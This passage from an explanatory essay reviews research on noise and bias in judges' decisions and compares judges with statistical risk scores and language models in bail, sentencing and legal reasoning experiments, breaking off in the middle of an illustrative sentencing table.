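In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found a similar effect among more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Misleading numbers affected the damages and sentences the judges chose. The experiments show that judges find it hard to disregard a number even when it carries no information, though real prosecutors don't choose their requests by dice, and a judge may learn something from what they ask for. In the deposit case, a landlord who claims the whole £900 could similarly get more for the same stain than one who claims £300.

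A judge's decision in one case can also affect the next. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted the previous one. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that streaks rarely happen by chance, so a judge who has just seen a strong claim may expect a weak one. Judges in these courts take cases in the order they arrive, and the study accounted for changes in the quality of claims over time by using other judges' recent grant rates in the same court. After two grants in a row, judges with moderate grant rates were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next claim than after two refusals, according to the ABA Journal's *Gambler's fallacy affects immigration judges, study says*.

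Chen and colleagues could not rule out a different explanation, in which an ordinary claim looks weak after a strong one. Under either explanation, an applicant is worse off because someone else's claim was strong. They estimate that the order of cases reversed about 2% of decisions. If that held for all 150,357 decisions in their data, it would affect about 3,000 people. The effect is still small compared with a gap of more than 80 points between two judges in the same building.

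The most famous finding about irrelevant influences on judges is also one of the weakest, though writers still use it to introduce the subject, as Czabán does in *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that tired judges refused requests because it was the easier option.

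Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that sensible planning could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick refusals. The pattern is real, and hunger or tiredness may have a modest effect on judges, but the pattern is not a reliable measure of that effect.

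### Bias against groups

If a court jails Black defendants more often than white ones, its judges may be biased, or the defendants' cases may differ in ways that judges can properly consider. Researchers can adjust for recorded facts such as the charge and past convictions, but judges also see things that aren't in the records.

Researchers can test judges for bias more reliably when courts assign cases at random. Suppose that Muslim judges acquit 24% of Muslim defendants, and non-Muslim judges acquit 20%. Random assignment gives both groups of judges a similar mix of Muslim defendants, so differences between the cases can't easily explain the gap. If both groups acquit non-Muslim defendants at the same rate, general leniency can't explain it either. The likely explanation is that judges favour defendants of their own religion.

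*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. Software inferred gender and religion from names with over 97% accuracy, and the researchers used a shared last name as a rough sign of shared caste. They compared defendants who faced the same charge in the same court and month but had different judges. On average, sharing a judge's gender, religion or last name made essentially no difference to the chance of acquittal or the speed of the decision. The data rule out an average advantage of more than 0.6 percentage points. Similar studies in other countries have routinely found effects of 5 to 20 points.

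Ash and colleagues found two exceptions. Defendants seemed to gain about two points from having a judge of the same religion during Ramadan, although the statistical evidence for this was marginal. Judges also favoured defendants who shared their uncommon last name. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the Indian study among evidence consistent with bias against outsiders, which fits these exceptions but not the main result. Ash and colleagues also found signs that researchers elsewhere had left null results unpublished, so the usual estimates of 5 to 20 points may be too high.

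The Indian result doesn't show that the courts treat Muslims or women fairly. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally harsh towards Muslims, the comparison would still show no difference between them. It would also miss any bias in whom the police arrest.

To detect a bias that all judges share, researchers need to estimate how defendants in each group would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) did this for New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. If one judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show how many people in each group miss court or get arrested again. No judge does this, but some release nearly everybody, and their cases are close to a random sample. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate the rate of misconduct for all defendants of each race.

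An invented example shows why this is enough. Suppose a court has 100 white and 100 Black defendants. Its records show how many it released and how many of those got into trouble. If we estimate by the method above that 20 of the white defendants and 30 of the Black defendants would get into trouble if the court released everyone, the other figures follow by subtraction.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
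|---|---|---|
| Released, out of 100 | 80 | 71 |
| Released and got into trouble | 12 | 15 |
| Would get into trouble if all were released | 20 | 30 |
| Of those who would get into trouble, share released | 12/20 = 60% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Of those who would not, share released | 68/80 = 85% | 56/70 = 80% |

The raw gap in release rates is nine points. Part of it arises because more of the Black defendants in the example would get into trouble. But among defendants who would behave the same way, a gap of five or ten points remains, averaging about six across all 200. In the real data, Arnold and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. They found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a stand-in for risk.

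This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of release rates, but it depends on the extrapolation, and new arrests partly reflect police behaviour. Many studies of randomly assigned judges also assume that a stricter judge jails everyone a more lenient judge would jail, plus some others. According to BI Norwegian Business School (2026), Henrik Sigstad tested how much this assumption matters using over 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, and found that the standard estimates remain accurate. Showing that a machine would be less biased would still require comparing judges with an algorithm on the same bail data.

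### When is disagreement an injustice?

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that noise is unfair even if it favours no group. They devote a chapter to criminal sentencing, as SADO's *Sentence Noise and Decision Hygiene*, an article from Michigan's public appellate defenders, points out. A central part of their case is that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the right sentence is 24 months and two judges give 18 and 30, the average is right but both sentences are wrong. Statisticians express this as:

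**average squared error = bias² + noise²**

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the sentences. The two judges have a bias of 0 and noise of 6 months, so their average squared error is 36. A machine that always gave 27 months would have a bias of 3 months and no noise, so its average squared error would be 9. By this measure the machine is much better, even though every sentence it gives is 3 months too long.

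The measure also treats a month too many as no worse than a month too few, which many people would reject. If we count only the excess months, the machine and the judges do equally badly, because the machine adds three months to every sentence and the judges add six months to half of them. The formula is a good reason to take noise seriously, but it doesn't show that replacing noise with a smaller bias is always an improvement.

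*The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the sceptical legal blog Simple Justice, considers a bench split equally between former prosecutors and former public defenders. Such a bench might be balanced overall, but each defendant gets only one of its judges.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that strict and lenient judges may disagree about how much risk is too much, so not all of the variation is necessarily error. The statute in the robbery case gives no numerical threshold. One judge might detain the man at a 20% risk of flight and another only at 40%, even if both estimate his risk correctly.

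This defence is less convincing for asylum, where a claim depends mainly on whether the applicant has good reason to fear persecution. If two Miami judges with similar cases grant 5% and 88% of them, they would disagree about at least 83 of every 100 applicants, and at least one judge must be wrong about most of those. We can't tell which one from the statistics. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that an unusually generous judge may be deciding fairly while most other judges are too strict.

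Even when both judges' views are reasonable, the defendant has a complaint. A judge who can explain why she thinks a 20% risk is too high still can't explain why this man should face her threshold while the next man faces her colleague's. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument against noise, because it holds even if nobody knows the right threshold.

People usually reply that judges need discretion to respond to facts that no rule anticipates, such as the defendant being in hospital on the day he missed court. Mamak et al. (2020), in *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation*, note that few people want identical sentences regardless of the offender's record and circumstances. But the need for discretion does not justify different sentences for the same file, as in the Polish exam. In practice, a rule strict enough to stop judges from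 disagreeing may also stop them from taking the hospital stay into account.

Consistency can also be bad if every judge applies the wrong standard. Atlanta's immigration court granted 12% of asylum claims from the countries studied in *Refugee Roulette*, compared with 40% nationally. Making every court as strict as Atlanta would have removed much of the inconsistency, but might have sent many people back to persecution. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, whose response to the study appears in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, cautioned against drastic remedies and thought some inconsistency has to be tolerated. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also reject quotas and don't think judges should be disciplined for their grant rates alone.

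Nobody defends letting a dice throw or an unrelated person's asylum claim affect a decision. Differences in leniency between judges are harder to condemn, but it would be better for a legislature or senior court to set a threshold publicly than for each defendant to get whichever one his judge prefers.

### What courts already do about it

Appeals are one of several ways courts can reduce variation. An appeal court can overturn a decision outside the range the law permits, but it usually leaves decisions within that range alone. Someone also has to bring the appeal, which is hard for the roughly one-third of asylum seekers who have no lawyer in the immigration courts. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought that review by the immigration appeals board had become weaker and called for more effective and independent review.

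Panels help most when judges largely agree. If 90% of judges would grant a claim, a majority of three randomly chosen judges will grant it about 97% of the time. If only 60% would grant it, the panel will grant it about 65% of the time, so the result depends almost as much on which judges hear the case as it would with a single judge. A panel is therefore better at correcting one judge's unusual mistake than at resolving a widespread disagreement among judges, and it takes three judges' time.

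Guidelines narrow the range of sentences more directly. After the US federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% to about 11%, according to Anderson and colleagues. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Poland changed its criminal law in 2015, partly to reduce sentencing disparities, but Mamak et al. describe the attempt as a failure.

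Training and supervision may also make decisions more consistent. The officers who decide asylum claims before they reach court were fairly consistent in some regional offices and very inconsistent in others. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think that training and review by supervisors could explain much of the consistency. In one of the inconsistent offices, an officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none.

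Written reasons let an appeal court check the law and the facts, and may make a judge think harder. They are less useful against influences the judge doesn't notice, because a lawyer who believes a dice throw didn't affect her decision will leave it out of her reasons.

The robbery defendant can ask a higher court to review his detention, but he may spend weeks in jail before it does. The tenant has less protection against inconsistent decisions, because one adjudicator decides her claim and the decision is final. The deposit scheme could at least measure the inconsistency by giving the same file to ten adjudicators and comparing their awards.

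## Are statistical risk scores fairer than judges in bail and sentencing?

Researchers have studied risk scores in real courts more than any other part of automated judging. American courts have used the scores for years and keep records of what defendants do after release. Close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a score before trial, according to a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

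### What the scores compute and how well they predict

Most of these tools are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) seem to be logistic regression results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome. The company that sells COMPAS publishes little about its formula, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one crime prediction tool in use as advanced machine learning, and it belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board.

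The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk score's accuracy. If fewer than 5% of defendants commit a new offence, a tool that labels everybody safe is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction 1.

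In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (2021), Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in the larger studies. If a tool with an AUC of 0.70 scores one person who goes on to have the predicted outcome, such as a new arrest, and one who does not, it will give the wrong person the higher score about three times in ten. That is clearly better than guessing, but many people still get misleading scores. Very few of the sentencing studies report calibration, although much of the COMPAS dispute was about it.

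An AUC doesn't show whether the tool beats a judge. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend pretrial tools, point to decades of research in which statistical predictions of behaviour were more accurate than unaided human ones. Laboratory comparisons with risk scores have given more mixed results. In one by Dressel and Farid, volunteers who read short descriptions of defendants did about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each guess whether it was right, which judges rarely do. Volunteers in later studies did considerably worse without that feedback. Even the volunteers without feedback saw only a few relevant facts about each defendant, while a judge also has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner, so a convincing comparison needs the decisions of real judges.

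### An algorithm and New York's judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Its data include about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release or detain the defendant. The cases come from the same court system where Arnold and colleagues measured racial bias. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict misconduct from information the judge also had at the hearing. The algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

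The researchers then had to find out whether the algorithm would have chosen better than the judges. This is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Jailed defendants may not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because judges can act on information that isn't in the data. Suppose two men have identical files, and the judge jails one of them because he threatened in court to leave the state. The data don't include the threat, so researchers who assume he is as safe as the released man will conclude that the judge jailed him for no reason.

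Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. In the invented example below, each group of judges receives 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Lenient judges | Strict judges | Lenient judges, then the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Released and missed court | 135 | 108 | 85 |

In the last column, the algorithm starts with the 900 people the lenient judges released and jails the 100 with the highest predicted risk. Of those 100, 50 missed court, so 85 cases of missed court remain. The strict judges jailed the same total number of people and had 108 cases. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because the lenient judges released everyone the algorithm picks.

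This comparison is fair to the strict judges, but it tests only part of what the algorithm would do. The lenient judges have already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of things only someone in the courtroom could see. The researchers also simulated an algorithm that ranks every defendant. This required outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they repeated the simulation under several assumptions about how risky those people were.

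In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure does not predict a similar fall in offenses such as robbery.

The study also suggests why there was so much room for improvement. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. The extra defendants that strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

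The researchers trained a second model to predict judges' decisions rather than misconduct, and its choices led to less crime than the judges' own. Such a model reproduces the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, but leaves out much of the case-to-case variation, or noise, in their decisions. Since the model did better than the judges, a good part of that variation was probably error.

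All of these gains are simulated. No court released anyone on this algorithm's advice, and a real judge might have ignored it. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the figures may not describe its courts today. Given what Arnold and colleagues found about the city's judges, an algorithm could be fairer than they were and still be unfair. A smaller racial gap in jailing doesn't by itself show that the algorithm treats people alike when they would behave alike, which is the standard Arnold and colleagues applied to the judges.

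### Replacing the worst decisions or all of them

A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may be mistaken, but she may also have information it lacks or care about something besides risk. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using the same New York data and weaker assumptions about the judges.

His test identifies decisions that no accurate predictor could have made. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, and 40% of them miss court. She also jails some defendants of the same race and age who have short records, and comparison with more lenient judges shows that at most 30% of those would have missed court. If she predicted accurately and used one threshold of acceptable risk for people of that race and age, the people she released should have been less risky on average than the people she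 jailed. Something she noticed in the courtroom can't explain the reversal, because information that improved her predictions would have helped her release the less risky defendants.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes of this kind about the risk of missing court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that this figure refers to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000, so it amounts to at least five people. The judges who made these mistakes usually responded too little to differences in risk, treating predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too much alike. The test catches only clear mistakes, so judges who passed it may still be poor predictors.

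The test depends on an assumption about what judges care about. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several versions of this assumption, in which a defendant's race, age or type of charge might make a judge more lenient, but anything else affected her decision only through her estimate of risk. They acknowledge that family circumstances could make the test misleading. If judges are reluctant to jail people with a certain kind of family life, and those people also miss court more often, a deliberate choice could look like a bad prediction.

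In a 2022 draft, Rambachan simulated two ways of using an algorithm. He scored each by combining the share of released defendants who miss court with the share of defendants in jail, assuming the worst about whatever the data left unknown. When the algorithm replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes, which were mostly about defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, the outcome was never worse than the judges' and up to 20% better. When it replaced every decision, the outcome depended on how much weight he gave to missed court dates compared with jail, and for some weights it was up to 25% worse than the judges'.

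The difference probably arises because judges have useful information in some cases and misuse what they have in others. If a defendant has missed court eight times, a judge who trusts his promise to return is likely to be wrong, and using the algorithm would correct her mistake. For someone in the middle of the range, like the robbery defendant with one missed date, a hospital letter could properly change the decision. Letting an algorithm decide every case would correct the first mistake but leave out the information in the letter. The result therefore supports limiting judges' discretion at the extremes more than it supports removing judges altogether.

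### The trial in Wisconsin

The randomised trial of the PSA described earlier took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trial's 1,891 cases. In each case, a judge had to choose between a signature bond, which lets the person go home without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money first. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the person's PSA scores and a recommendation for one of these options.

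Randomisation also helps with the selective-labels problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond must be about the same in both halves, so if the judge gave signature bonds to more of them in one half, she must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on fewer. The researchers can therefore measure how the score changed each kind of error, even though they never learn the total number of errors.

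| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 70% | 76% |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but her error rates for new crime did not change significantly, and a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports the same for missed court dates and violent crime. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's own table that is the rate of agreement among cases where the judge had not seen it.)

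The PSA didn't decide alone for any group in the trial, but the researchers could still estimate a range for how well it would have done. The records show what people did after the judge gave them a signature bond, even when the PSA had recommended cash bail. They don't show what people would have done with a signature bond when the PSA recommended one but the judge imposed cash bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail for substantially more people than the judge's decisions did. Its overall error rate for new crime was significantly worse than the judge's only among non-white arrestees, although race is not one of its inputs. In the draft, its overall error rate for violent crime was significantly worse across the whole sample. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person,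 was also harsher than the judge.

Whether this makes the judge better depends partly on how bad each type of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge's decisions are preferable if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond for a person who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't clearly favour either the judge or the score. The score was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from one-hundredth to 100.

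The New York study set up its comparison differently, so these findings don't necessarily contradict it. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges who jailed the same number of people. The PSA recommended cash bail much more often than the Wisconsin judge imposed it, so it was bound to recommend more unnecessary cash bail unless it predicted very well. The local formula that turns the scores into a recommendation may be partly to blame, since it reflects how much risk officials are willing to accept. A more lenient formula would have produced fewer unnecessary cash bails from the same scores. But recommending cash bail more often should also have caught more people who went on to offend, and the trial found no clear evidence that it did. The New York algorithm also used much more information than the PSA's nine factors.

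The two studies agree about where a score is most useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges should see or follow the PSA only in cases with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence, but the best rule for when to provide the score reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

The trial took place in one county, and the published analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases. Cash bail doesn't always lead to detention, since some people pay it and go home. The trial also tested a simple tool, so it doesn't rule out benefits from a better one. Despite these limits, it remains the strongest evidence about what happens when a real judge receives a real score, and it found almost no effect.

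An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men it rated risky. An existing gap between men and women grew, while racial differences hardly changed.

Scores have affected decisions more in other places. Albright (2024) studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Her explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the released person then commits a violent crime. If so, recommendations worked partly by changing judges' incentives, and judges might have become more lenient even if they had learned nothing new from the score.

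Good evidence on sentencing is scarcer. Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges always followed the score. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues worked to avoid. A wider review, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, concluded that these tools may help reduce incarceration without endangering the public, but that much of the research is of poor quality and few studies had tested for racial disparities.

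### From better predictions to fairer decisions

Even if a future score clearly predicted better than judges, it would still matter what it predicted. Most studies count new arrests or convictions, so the objection about policing from the COMPAS dispute applies here too. Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit a new offence. If the police arrest 100 of those offenders in the first neighbourhood but only 50 in the second, a score could correctly give people a 10% risk of arrest in the first and 5% in the second. A court that detained everyone with a risk above 8% would then jail only people from the first neighbourhood, although the two groups offend equally often.

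Testing the score on more arrest data would not expose the problem. The problem can also get worse over time, because past arrests and convictions often count toward the next score. When an algorithm predicts arrests better than judges do, some of its advantage may come from predicting where the police will be.

Defenders of scores can reply that judges read the same arrest records. A judge who knows how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood might discount an arrest there, but she may not, and a score's designers can change what it counts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend placing more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on law enforcement, such as missed court dates. This supports the New York result, which mainly used that outcome, but not the PSA in Wisconsin, where the score alone was harsher than the judge for missed court dates too. Missed court dates are also an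 imperfect measure, because they include people who were in hospital as well as people who fled.

Judges may also lawfully consider more than risk. Suppose a judge releases a woman with a 30% risk of missing court because she is the only carer for two children, and detains a man with a 25% risk who has no dependants. Researchers who measured only missed court dates would count this as a mistake. But the law limits what judges may consider at a bail hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their results held when they allowed for judges favouring defendants with jobs or spouses.

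The reply works less well for sentencing, where judges usually also consider what the offence deserves and whether the sentence will deter other people. Young people, for example, tend to reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges treat youth as a reason for mercy because a young offender may be less to blame. Even a score that predicted reoffending perfectly would give such a judge only part of the information she needs. Virginia's use of a score is easier to defend because the legislature had the narrow aim of keeping low-risk people out of prison, which depends on predicting risk.

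Some people object to jailing anyone on a prediction, however accurate. Julia Dressel, who ran the laboratory comparison with Farid, told the magazine Yale Scientific that courts shouldn't take away anyone's liberty on the basis of risk before a fair trial. She praised New York's bail reform, which according to the magazine let people arrested for non-violent crimes go home regardless of their perceived risk. This is a serious objection to detaining the robbery defendant, but it applies equally when a judge estimates his risk in her head. It is a reason to jail fewer people before trial, but it gives no reason to prefer judges to scores in cases where courts still detain people based on risk.

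A narrower objection is that using a score means jailing a man for what people like him have done. The robbery defendant could fairly say that he is not responsible for other people who missed court. The usual reply is that judges can't avoid this either. If a judge thinks a man will probably return because he has a job and a home, she is relying on what such men generally do, and she may be going by a few cases she happens to remember. The score is at least based on many cases and applies the same weights to everyone.

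This reply seems right about prediction, but a judge, unlike a score, can ask the defendant why he missed court and change her estimate. His answer can affect how much his record counts against him, though this helps him only if she listens and weighs it well. Neither her estimate nor the score can show whether he would actually come back. If 30% of people in his position miss court, a court that jails them all jails seven people who would have come back for every three who would not. A more accurate score could reduce the number of people jailed needlessly, but the rest would still be in jail because of a risk of missing court, even though they would have come back.

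## Do language models decide cases more fairly than judges?

A language model can read the hospital letter that a risk score leaves out. In principle, it could respond to the facts of one person's case, as a judge can, and still apply the same standard to everyone. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving models written cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. In several of these tests, the models followed the law more closely than the judges did, and their answers varied less. It is harder to say whether this makes them fairer, partly because people disagree about what a judge should do when a rule gives a harsh result, and partly because models in other tests changed their answers for bad reasons.

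### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o an appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), who ran that experiment for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had adapted the appeal from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge had 55 minutes to read briefs on a single point of law and decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, for reasons with no legal relevance, and whether an earlier ruling (a precedent) supported the lower court or went against it.

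The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, and a group of students had done the same.

The experiment with the judges was small, with 32 participants by Spamann and Klöhn's count and 31 by Posner and Saran's, so each comparison is between groups of about 16. A gap of 30 points between groups that size can arise by chance, so the precedent may have swayed some judges without showing up in the results. The precedent was also weak by design, and a judge can have good legal reasons for giving a weak precedent little weight. The evidence that judges responded to the defendant is therefore stronger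 than the evidence that they ignored the law.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They describe their attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to take sympathy into account. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

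### A car accident and two states' laws

Their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested newer models on a more technical problem, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that earlier study, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota and the accident was in Kansas or Nebraska, so the judges had to work out which state's law applied. The answer could determine whether the law capped the damages. Some judges were supposed to follow an old rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a modern standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and gives the judge more discretion.

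GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did.

The judges probably weren't guessing, although tossing a coin to choose between the two possible answers would also have scored about 50%. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reports that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If the cap applies in half the cases, a judge who always fully compensates injured people is following a consistent policy but is legally correct only half the time.

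Klerman and Spamann report some bias towards plaintiffs, the people who sue, but none towards the more sympathetic side, in a summary of their paper that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws. The large effect of sympathy in the war-crimes appeal may therefore not be typical of judges. The conclusion that sympathy sways judges but not models relies on one experiment with about 30 judges, and a larger experiment found no such effect on judges.

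### Is it good to follow the letter of the law?

Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the standard allows. The 52% figure is evidence against the judges only if they should have given the formally correct answer. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about formalism, which means deciding by the letter of the rule, regardless of sympathy or whether the result is just.

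Defenders of formalism can point to the war-crimes appeal, where two defendants in the same legal position had very different chances because of legally irrelevant facts. The judges left those facts out of their written reasons, which discussed precedent and policy instead. Even if the judges' sympathy was wise, lawyers couldn't rebut a consideration that the judges never mentioned.

Posner disagrees. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises his April 2026 lecture on the question. He granted that judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong in the car accident case and that the models did not. But he said that law students apply the law just as rigidly as the models, and asked whether his audience would want law students as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and miss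 the motives and institutional pressures that also shape decisions. On this view, models do what judges claim to do, but it would be rash to assume that courts would work well if judges actually did it.

The comparison with students doesn't show that the judges' departures from the law were wise. Judges could be better than students overall and still be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant. To show that the departures were wise, someone would have to examine and defend them, and neither experiment does this.

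Commentators have interpreted the same result differently. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, a July 2026 overview, describes GPT-4o as a competent judge, less swayed by sympathy than real ones. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges had shown either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that the two might be the same. Posner and Saran themselves left open whether the model was a better or worse judge. They thought the answer might depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy.

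The deposit case shows why each view is attractive. Suppose the scheme gives both sides 14 days to send evidence, and the tenant sends her photographs on the fifteenth day because she was at a funeral. A formalist adjudicator ignores the photographs, and she loses her £900. Most people would want an exception. But if adjudicators make exceptions for tenants whose stories move them, a tenant who writes badly, or is too embarrassed to explain, will lose where a more appealing one would win. The scheme could write an exception for bereavement into its rules, and a model could apply it to everyone. That would solve both problems for bereaved tenants, but not for tenants with good excuses that the rules didn't anticipate.

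The law gives much less explicit direction in the detention case. Facts that might arouse sympathy, such as the defendant's family ties, are legally relevant there, and a model's success at ignoring irrelevant facts is little evidence of how well it would weigh relevant ones.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested that kind of weighing more directly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the result, whereas the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the rules when instructed to decide justly. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Katz and Zamir had slightly more success than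 Posner and Saran in making models less rigid, by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

This gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the models' instructions. A human judge can decide in each case whether to put the rule or a just result first. With these models, the person writing the instructions would largely make that choice for every litigant at once, in a single sentence. The choice would at least be in writing, where a legislature or a senior court could review it.

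### Close to the average sentence

The most favourable result for the models on sentencing comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), by Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon. They asked 123 retired judges to sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and gave the same cases to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Some prompts only asked for a sentence, some included worked examples, and some asked the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models may therefore be more accurate than judges.

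An invented example shows why that conclusion is too strong. Suppose five judges sentence a man from an unpopular minority. A just sentence would be 5 years, but most of the judges are prejudiced against him, so their average sentence is 7. A program always gives 7 years for this offence, without reading the case.

| | Sentence in years | Distance from the average | Distance from the just sentence |
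|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge C | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge D | 8 | 1 | 3 |
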